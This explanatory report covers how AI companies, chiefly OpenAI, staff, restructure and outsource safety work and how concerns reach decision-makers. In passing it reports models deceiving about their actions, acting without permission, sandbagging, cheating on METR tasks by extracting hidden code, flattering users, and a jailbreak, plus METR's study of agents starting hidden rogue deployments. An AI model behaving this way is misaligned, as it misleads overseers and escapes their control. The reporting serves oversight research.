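# Safety staffing, outsourcing and the raising of safety concerns in AI companies

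## How does a safety concern reach the people who decide?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ safety staff, whose main work is to study, test, limit or review the risks of those models. Safety staff work under commercial pressure to release models sooner or spend less, which may come from rivals, investors, revenue targets or a planned share listing. In response, a company may cut or reorganise its safety teams, shorten its tests, or hand part of the work to outside firms, contract workers or software. Such changes affect what the company knows about its models. They may also affect whether employees who see a problem try to tell someone who could act on it, and whether the message reaches that person.

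OpenAI is a convenient example because it has published its procedure for deciding on releases, but other developers' arrangements differ. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists features that the companies' policies share, such as internal and external oversight and conditions for halting development, but stresses that each policy is unique.

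### The kinds of safety work

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as intended and stay responsive to human oversight. They do much of this during training, for instance by adjusting the reward signals so that a model scores worse when it cheats on a task or misreports its work.

Evaluators test for dangerous capabilities by measuring what harm a model could cause, in the wrong hands or by itself. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), they concentrate on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Every covered model goes through automated tests. If those leave doubt, human experts or outside laboratories may carry out slower "deep dives". A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of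 dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time in *Path to Astra* (2026), after the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack.

Engineers then build safeguards by training the model to refuse harmful requests, adding filters and monitors, and confining the model to isolated computers. When OpenAI tested whether its models could be tricked into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

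In deployment review, an internal process, senior managers use evidence from evaluators and engineers to decide whether a model may be used or released, and under what safeguards. Incident response begins once a model is in use. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that monitor use, act against violations and pass what they learn back to the teams upstream. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, an incident can come to light through automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then grade its severity, look for the cause, contain the damage and check whether the law requires the company to report it.

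Outsiders take part in several of these activities. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims.

### One concern, five steps

The first step is for someone to notice a possible problem. Suppose an evaluator is testing an unreleased model on questions about making a biological weapon, and the score falls just below the warning level the company set in advance. The evaluator then reads the transcripts and sees that the model gave up on several questions that an earlier version had answered.

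Next, someone has to judge the matter important. The odd answers could be due to chance. The test could have been set up badly and failed to draw out what the model can do, or the model could be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework treats any single attempt to measure a capability as a lower bound, so this doubt is reasonable. Settling it would take computing power and perhaps several days, and the launch date is approaching.

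The evaluator then has to tell a colleague or team lead about the doubt, and the message must then reach someone with authority. At OpenAI, staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect how the results are interpreted. Whoever writes the report can describe the evaluator's doubt at length, mention it briefly or leave it out.

Finally, the person with authority may respond by ordering a new test, adding safeguards or delaying the release. They may also examine the concern carefully and reject it for good reasons, so a launch that goes ahead despite an objection is not in itself a failure.

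A concern must pass every step in turn, so modest losses at each one add up. In a hypothetical case where each step succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the rest, only about 59 concerns in 100 would get through all five (0.9 to the fifth power). A company that records fewer concerns than before may therefore have safer models, worse tests or quieter employees, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

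In April 2025, a concern about a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, reached the people deciding at OpenAI but did not stop the launch. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no test for it in its deployment process. The people deciding knew of the testers' unease but launched the model because of the user trial's results. They began withdrawing it within days and later said that launching it was wrong. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good.

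In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns that researchers had raised during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor and pushed ahead without permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The researchers had test scores to support their concerns, while the GPT-4o testers had only an impression. OpenAI also gave up relatively little by stopping, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the chief executive, Sam Altman, said the new model would not have been good for users anyway. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what happens when safety and revenue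 conflict.

### Who decides at OpenAI

The evaluator's report goes first to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deep dive. If the model has crossed one, the group also reads a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways harm could happen, the protections against each, and the remaining risk. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose other conditions.

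The group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. That person can also decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster" under the framework. Leadership appoints the group's chair, appoints its members for one-year terms, and controls the resources for carrying out the framework.

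An advantage of this arrangement is that one identifiable person answers for each decision. Critics want the advisers to have more influence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses AI companies' safety practices, recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's power to override the group. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, draw on older industries and call for a "risk owner" responsible for each risk, oversight by the board, and an audit function that can challenge decisions and is insulated from peer pressure. The advisory group can hardly serve as that audit function while its members are chosen by the executives it would challenge.

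OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives. Since the company's restructuring in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, reports that the committee can require safeguards and halt releases. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for information had held up other models. But its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company. When OpenAI made the committee independent, it said that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. An evaluator's doubt that takes this path reaches the committee through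 the executives whose decisions the committee is supposed to check.

The written procedure is also out of date. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so its text did not reflect the new corporate structure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, says the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it moves from internal use to the public. The determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, a phrase that does not specify which ones the group sees.

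The path is much shorter in emergencies. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that pages the safety, security and research teams when automated monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The people who receive the warning can act on it, and they are expected to stop if they are unsure, whereas an evaluator who doubts a test score has no such default.

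### Other routes

Team discussion is the most common way to raise a concern. A colleague can often settle a doubt in a few minutes, though perhaps nobody present can delay a release. OpenAI also has a formal channel, its Raising Concerns Policy, through which any employee can report possible violations of the Preparedness Framework or problems with how the company carries it out. The company has committed to tracking these reports and investigating them as appropriate. Employees may also ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, so an evaluator has some chance of finding out whether a concern reached the people who decide.

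A concern can also go outside the company, to regulators or the public. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger through a formal channel, to an authority or to the public, with legal protection that varies by route and place. Older industries have mapped these routes in more detail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees nuclear power plants, and its *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) suggests that employers teach staff about several routes: the manager, quality and corrective-action programmes, a separate concerns programme or ombudsman, the NRC itself and the Department of Labor. The guidance is voluntary and covers contractors and subcontractors as well as employees.

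### Speaking, silence and punishment

Safety voice means reporting a perceived hazard to someone who could act on it. *How Safety Climate Impacts Safety Voice* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2022) defines it more narrowly, as speaking up about workplace hazards to avoid personal injury, but the hazards of an AI model fall largely on people outside the company. The paper distinguishes safety voice from general employee voice, which aims to improve performance. An evaluator uses safety voice when telling a team lead that the biology test looks unreliable, but not when suggesting a cheaper way to run it.

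Silence means deliberately withholding a concern from people who could act on it, as when an evaluator distrusts a result but signs the report without saying so. The term doesn't cover an evaluator who never noticed the problem.

Psychological safety is the shared belief that people can speak up or admit an error without being punished or humiliated. In a team that has it, an evaluator can say the day before a launch that they may have set up a test wrongly.

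Retaliation is punishing someone for raising a concern, for example by firing, demoting or excluding them. Under the NRC's guidance, a harmful change to someone's job counts as retaliatory only if the employer made it at least partly because the person had engaged in protected activity, such as reporting a possible violation. Taking the evaluator off release testing for questioning a score is retaliation, but doing so because the whole project has ended is not. During job cuts, it can be impossible for outsiders to tell the two apart.

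A chilling effect occurs when people speak less because of what they saw happen, or fear will happen, to those who spoke. Two colleagues of the reassigned evaluator might leave their own doubts out of the next report. The NRC observed in a policy statement that the effect can occur simply because fellow workers perceive retaliation, so even an innocent reassignment may cause it if nobody explains the reason. In *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns*, the commission says it wants employees free to raise concerns "regardless of the merits of the concern". This freedom matters because nobody can know whether the evaluator's doubt is mistaken until somebody has looked into it.

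### Three changes that people run together

"Cutting safety" can mean giving safety work less money, time or computing power; employing fewer safety staff or scattering them across the company; or outsourcing, which means giving outside organisations or contract workers the work that employees did or could do. A company can do any one of these without the others. For example, it can close a safety team but spend more on safety overall, or keep all its staff but halve the time for tests. Companies often make several of these changes together, so it is hard to say which one caused staff to stay silent about a concern. The effects suggested below are hypotheses.

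Less money, time or computing power should mainly make it harder to notice and judge safety problems. An evaluator with three days instead of three weeks, for example, would run the automated tests but skip the transcripts. Tight resources could also make companies less likely to act, because safeguards take computing power and time. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors, and after an incident in July 2026 it paused part of its training for two weeks. People may also speak up less. Sun and colleagues cite a study by Mathisen and others in which heavy job demands discouraged people from raising safety concerns and control over their own work encouraged them to do so.

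With fewer safety staff, fewer people are looking for problems, and those who remain may lack the experience to tell real warnings from false alarms. Job insecurity, the perception that one's job may be lost or made worse, could discourage them from speaking up. Concerns could also be harder to pass on if the manager who knew whom to call has left. Spreading safety staff across product teams may break up a group whose members would have backed one another, but it also puts them close to the work, where they might notice problems earlier.

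Outsourcing could strengthen or weaken the same step. A specialist firm may notice problems that employees miss, but it may also miss problems they would have caught, because it sees less of the model. Its staff could be franker because they have no career at the developer to protect, but the firm may want its contract renewed. Passing the concern on looks like the step most at risk, since the concern has to go from one organisation to another and the developer may control what the outsiders can report. Campos and colleagues ask developers to commit to not interfering with or suppressing outside findings, arguing that outsiders may spot risks the company has overlooked. Outsiders also cannot delay a release themselves, and under its Frontier Governance Framework OpenAI "may" seek their input but does not have to. If software takes over the monitoring, no one has to risk their job to raise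 an alarm, but the software covers only the activity that someone has connected it to, and a person still has to decide how to respond.

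## Have AI companies cut their safety staff and budgets?

OpenAI closed three teams between May 2024 and February 2026, and in July 2026 it merged its safety and research organisations. The staff who stayed moved to other teams or got new managers, so these were reorganisations rather than layoffs. OpenAI lost many safety staff, mostly through resignations. There is better evidence that some safety work got less computing power and testing time than the people doing it expected. Much less is known about other developers, partly because they do not publish how many safety staff they employ.

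### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Researchers need compute (computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips) to run experiments on large models, so it is as much a part of their budget as money.

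The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was closing the team and reassigning them. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to the promised amount. It got a share of the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but the sources said leadership routinely refused the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

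It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody told the team how to count the 20%. One source said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI would have been on schedule if it had provided only a small share in the first ten months. OpenAI had also pledged the computing power to the problem and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work by other groups. The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips.

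The refused requests are therefore better evidence of a shortage than the missed percentage. One source told Kahn that the lack of chips held back the team's more ambitious experiments. Five sources said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. Either way, the vague promise set no schedule, so the team could not show that it was behind and was in a weak position to complain.

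### Staff who left and staff who moved

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team during a run of departures. In May 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* listed eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left the company. OpenAI had reportedly fired two of them for allegedly leaking information, and the others appear to have left by choice.

Nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had left by August 2024, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 of roughly 30 people remained, and described the exits as people "individually giving up". *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) also quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said the company was proud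 of its safety record.

Kokotajlo had left in April, so this is an outsider's estimate. It excludes new hires and staff who worked on the safety of current products. It shows that a particular kind of researcher was leaving quickly, but the total number of safety staff could have risen in the same months.

A resignation can weaken a company's safety work as much as a layoff, because the company loses someone who knew what to look for. If the most worried employees leave first, those who stay may also be less inclined to object. But resignations give the remaining staff less reason than layoffs do to fear for their own jobs, so job insecurity is a weaker explanation for any silence that follows.

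OpenAI later closed two smaller teams. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Miles Brundage, whose AGI Readiness team thought about policies to help the company and society, had left. OpenAI disbanded the team and other departments absorbed it, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism. In early 2026 the company closed its Mission Alignment team and moved the seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That team had existed since September 2024 to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and left in July. Testing models was not the main job of either team, so OpenAI probably lost advice about its direction more than checks on any particular release.

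Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in August 2026 after less than a year. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*, Bakalar was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, so the departure may have left the company without one.

### Safety joins research

In July 2026, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff he planned to leave. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo seen by Maxwell Zeff of Wired that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, then vice-president of research and head of alignment, would become vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain would run safety systems under Glaese, at first as interim head. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead.

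Chen's reason was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which had led to "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to Wired, Chen said that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

Nothing in the memo, as Zeff describes it, suggests cuts to safety staff or budgets. Safety concerns now go to Glaese, who has led alignment work and so should understand them well. But Glaese is now also responsible for research progress, and can settle a conflict between safety and research before anyone more senior hears of it.

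Senior executives outside safety were also leaving OpenAI, which makes the company's motives hard to judge and the loss of its safety leaders weaker evidence that it singled out safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer left in the same weeks, as OpenAI prepared for a share listing. Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, also left in July. The company was under commercial pressure at the time. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) puts its annual revenue at about $40 billion in August, up from $24 billion at the end of 2025, while Anthropic's had reportedly grown from $9 billion to $47 billion by May.

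### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI reportedly split the team's work among existing teams, made different senior staff responsible for biological and cyber risks, and called the change "streamlining". The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), based on that report, adds that nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since February, moved to studying AI systems that improve themselves.

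OpenAI told several outlets that it had not disbanded the team. Its spokesperson pointed to research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all report to Jain, the head of safety. Engadget apologised for the first version of its article *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and said it understood that the only change was Scandinaro's exit as head. The Next Web added OpenAI's denial to its article but kept the original text, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

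In both accounts, separate people lead on separate risks and Scandinaro no longer heads the whole. The accounts disagree about whether those people still form a team, and OpenAI's earlier statements don't settle it. When a previous head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete that preparedness work was already distributed across several teams. But OpenAI later hired Scandinaro to lead it, and the company still listed Preparedness among its safety teams and projects in a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. OpenAI may have rebuilt a central team and then disbanded it, or Preparedness may have been a loose grouping all along, in which case the report and the denial could both be partly right.

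No one disputes that OpenAI's Preparedness team had three heads in under three years. Aleksander Mądry led it until OpenAI reassigned him in July 2024, followed by Candela and then Scandinaro, who led it for about five months. An evaluator who stayed throughout would have had to work out several times whom to tell about a doubtful result, and each new head would have had to learn which evaluators' doubts were usually right.

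The Next Web also notes that in early August, just after the reported change, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of the model's cyber abilities. In September, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company was evidently able to stop a model under the new structure, though it did not say who made the August decision.

### One central team or several?

If a safety team sees a model only at the end of development, engineers have already made most of the important choices. Safety staff who sit with the engineers can object while changes are still easy to make. A separate team can also antagonize the people it needs to persuade. Safety experts told Aaron Holmes of The Information in 2024 that walling off Superalignment from the rest of research might have been a mistake all along, because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Central teams can also become a place where people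 file warnings that nobody acts on, according to The Next Web.

The history of the Superalignment team supports this side to some extent. The team had its own name, famous leaders and a public promise of resources, but it still lost the arguments about chips, so being a separate team evidently did not give it power.

On the other hand, a central team is clearly responsible for the final assessment, so colleagues know where to take a concern and outsiders know whom to question afterwards. The team's managers don't depend on a product launch for their success, so they can push back against people who do.

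A central team also sees different groups' results together. Suppose one group finds that a model has become better at breaking into computers but is still below the warning level, and another finds that it conceals its mistakes more often. Each group might reasonably report a tolerable result, but someone who read both reports would worry that the model could break into a computer and hide it. Groups at OpenAI already had trouble sharing information. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

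Working close to engineering should help people notice and judge a problem, while a central team should help more with getting the concern to someone who will act. OpenAI's arrangement, by its own account, tries to do both, because the specialists report to Jain and the Safety Advisory Group considers all the risk categories. The weak point is that Jain also has to run the rest of safety systems. Either design could work or fail depending on who decides the specialists' pay and promotion and whether they can get a launch delayed, and an organisation chart does not show these things.

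### Testing time

A company can also reduce its safety work without reassigning anyone, by giving the same people fewer days for each model. Ten evaluators with 20 working days have 200 person-days to evaluate a model, but if the company launches earlier and leaves them five days, they have 50. Doubling the number of releases also reduces the time available for each model, unless the company hires more staff or automates some of the work.

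According to Meyer, OpenAI's staff had nine days to test GPT-4o in 2024. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. When Obsolete asked about this, a spokesperson referred to the newly updated Preparedness Framework, said that "our safety practices continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that talk of reduced testing was not "very fair". The reply, as Obsolete quotes it, gives no testing time for any model.

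Shorter testing could be harmless if software now does in hours work that took people weeks. It is more worrying if evaluators have to skip slow steps, such as repeating a test that gave an odd result. It is impossible to tell which has happened from the number of days alone.

OpenAI also narrowed what it tests. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, pointed out that OpenAI's updated framework no longer included an earlier promise to test models after extra training on risky tasks such as bioengineering. Such training helps show the most a determined expert could do with a model. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI confirmed that it had not done this testing for GPT-5.5. It argued that testing a version without refusals was enough because it does not release the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. That argument is reasonable for misuse by customers, who cannot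 retrain the model freely, but it is less reassuring if someone steals the weights.

Figures from after 2025 are scarce. OpenAI told the institute that the longest continuous access it gave an outside evaluator before a recent release was more than two weeks. The survey's next option was more than three weeks, so the true figure was probably between two and three. This is weak evidence of how long OpenAI's own staff had. OpenAI also said that outside evaluators finished their tests only after the model was in broad use inside the company. Its newer requirement of a safety review before internal use may change that.

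Chen's memo confirms that releases were coming faster in 2026. But OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the July incident and abandoned a launch in September. It seems likely that routine releases now get less calendar time for testing than in 2023, though an alarming result can still extend it. Outsiders cannot check this without testing dates for each model.

### Other companies and the missing numbers

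For the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to list their technical safety teams and give the approximate number of full-time staff. Five companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It reported "10+" people in a team that works on immediate product safety.

OpenAI named eight teams and projects without saying how many people worked on them. Anthropic listed groups for alignment science, interpretability, safeguards and red-teaming (attacking its own models to find weaknesses). Meta named two teams. Google DeepMind left the question blank but described its safety testing elsewhere in the survey, so the blank is not evidence of how many safety staff it has. Anthropic and Google DeepMind may have expanded their safety teams considerably, but these answers include no staffing figures that would show whether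 they did.

The index's reviewers found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI did not return the survey, so it may do some safety work that it has not disclosed. Even if the reviewers are right, their finding covers only xAI's current safety work and is not evidence of a cut. Google's safety work is also hard to judge from outside. Obsolete noted in April 2025 that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then widely considered the most capable model, without a safety report. Google may have tested the model thoroughly without publishing the results.

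OpenAI's reorganisations are unusually well documented because current and former employees have talked to journalists. This makes OpenAI the best company to study to learn how such changes happen, but it does not mean that OpenAI has cut more than its rivals.

Headcounts would be hard to interpret even if companies published them. An engineer who builds filters against misuse could count as safety staff or product staff. Goldman reported that when Superalignment closed, some researchers moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. The number of people in safety teams therefore fell by more than the amount of safety work. A safety team can also grow while the rest of the company grows faster, leaving each evaluator with more models to check.

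Money raises a similar problem. In its survey response, OpenAI cited its nonprofit foundation's pledge to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as a core area that includes independent testing and safety research. The investment could do a lot of good, but it would not by itself give evaluators inside OpenAI more time before a launch.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has no publicly known staff of its own, although Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI's nonprofit foundation had hired people for grantmaking and general operations by September 2026. OpenAI's restructuring agreements require the company to give the foundation the resources and personnel it reasonably needs. The committee may have help that OpenAI has never announced, so the group wants the company to publish specific figures for the committee's funding, staff and access to technology,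 which outsiders could follow from year to year. Those figures still would not cover safety work that OpenAI has given to contractors or software.

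## What safety work have AI companies moved to outsiders or automated?

AI companies mostly use third-party evaluators to add to their own safety testing rather than replace it. Contract workers and software are more likely to do work that employees used to do or could do, but companies publish much less about them. The terms of these arrangements affect who can find out about a safety concern.

### Who pays the evaluators and who sets the questions

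OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that they had each commissioned outside tests of their most capable public model before releasing it. Z.ai said it had not. Most evaluators specialise. Apollo Research looks for deception, SecureBio for biological dangers and Irregular for hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, also test models. Companies cannot always get the evaluator they want. METR did not test OpenAI's GPT-5.5 directly, because it was short of capacity and already busy with a longer assessment of the company.

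OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline payment. In the institute's survey, OpenAI listed only METR and the two government bodies as having no financial ties to it. Google DeepMind also pays its evaluators, and says it checks beforehand that they do not depend on it commercially. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no pay for its work, though companies give it access to models and tokens, the units they use to measure usage.

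A fixed fee removes an evaluator's most direct incentive to please the developer, but the developer still decides whom to invite next time. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, experts worry about evaluators' independence for this reason. An evaluator that refuses payment has the same problem, because it cannot test an unreleased model without an invitation.

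Outside evaluators have more say over what is tested than outside reviewers do. When OpenAI commissions an independent evaluation, the outside team applies its own methods to an early version of the model. In a methodology review, outsiders check tests that OpenAI has designed and run. OpenAI used this kind of review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Its staff retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the method and results, and OpenAI changed the final procedure in response. It also published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations. Few outsiders have the computing power to repeat such an experiment, so a review may be the best check available, but the reviewers start from the company's idea of what could go wrong.

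OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also advises evaluators on method, asking those who test capabilities to run at least one baseline through Codex, the company's tool for letting models carry out long tasks. A weak set-up can make a model look safer than it is. When the UK institute raised the budget for a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. The advice should make the tests tougher, but it also gives OpenAI some influence over how outsiders test.

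The evaluator still has to interpret the results, and this can matter more than the set-up. METR tried to estimate the length of the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a human. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement.

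### What evaluators may see

Evaluators usually access a model remotely, through the same kind of interface as customers' software. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave some of them a "helpful-only" version, which is not trained to refuse harmful requests and has no filters, and showed the model's reasoning to those who needed it. Meta reported giving the same level of access to its model, but did not mention whether evaluators could see its reasoning. Google DeepMind switched off the filters relevant to each tester's field. All three companies let evaluators send more queries than customers can, but still limited the number.

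None of this guarantees that an evaluator sees the product the public will use. In six hours of expert work, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method of getting past its safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the institute could not properly test the final configuration. The institute was best placed to judge the fix because it had found the jailbreak, but it could not confirm at launch that the fix worked.

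Timing also limits what outside tests can achieve. OpenAI's outside tests ended only after staff were widely using the model, so they could not inform the decision to let staff use it. That matters if the danger lies in what a model could do on the developer's own computers. Another developer told the Future of Life Institute that its outside tests had ended before broad internal use.

### What evaluators may publish

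OpenAI's contracts give it substantial control over the release of evaluators' results from unreleased models. In excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, confidential information covers what the company tells an evaluator, the evaluator's own findings from an unreleased model, and the terms of the contract. Evaluators may use their work for non-commercial research, but they need OpenAI's written approval before publishing or disclosing any of it. One excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and permits disclosures that the law requires. Once a model is public, evaluators can test the public version and publish freely, but by then OpenAI has already decided to launch it.

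METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post about it. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, not for unwelcome conclusions, and it says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But it warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as robust oversight. OpenAI says its reviews also cover factual accuracy, and a dispute about accuracy can easily be about how dangerous a model is.

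Other developers also control, or have sought to control, what is published about outside reviews. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it publishes its own high-level summaries of outside findings and has the final say over them. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect trade secrets, although Anthropic had become more open as talks went on.

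Anthropic is now developing three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's latest risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact their work, but they can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. METR is in the top tier. It has similar publication rights, and its staff work inside the company as embedded assessors.

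These terms let an evaluator raise a concern with the developer, which is usually the right place to start. But if the developer decides to launch anyway, an evaluator who needs approval to publish has few other people to tell before the model is public.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR negotiated looser terms for a pilot project with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

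Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, along with private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a single public report. The companies had no right to approve it, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them hard to shut down.

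The project examined companies at a point in time rather than at a model launch, so it could cover models the public had never used. It also had no approval clause like the one that later made METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol a weak form of oversight.

METR disclosed the concessions it made in return. A company could leave at any time before it approved the use of its information, without anyone announcing that it had taken part. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR noted this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says a number of interesting details were removed without a note. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

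The right to leave silently is the most worrying of these concessions. A company that expected to look bad had the most reason to use it, so readers cannot know whether the four that stayed are typical of those that started. METR also had a reason to avoid upsetting anyone until the approvals arrived. Still, four rivals might not have opened their records at the same time without this right. METR believes its conclusions stand despite the concessions.

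### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of the periodic reports in which Anthropic argues that the risk from its models is acceptable. These reviews show what an outsider can add after the company has done its own analysis.

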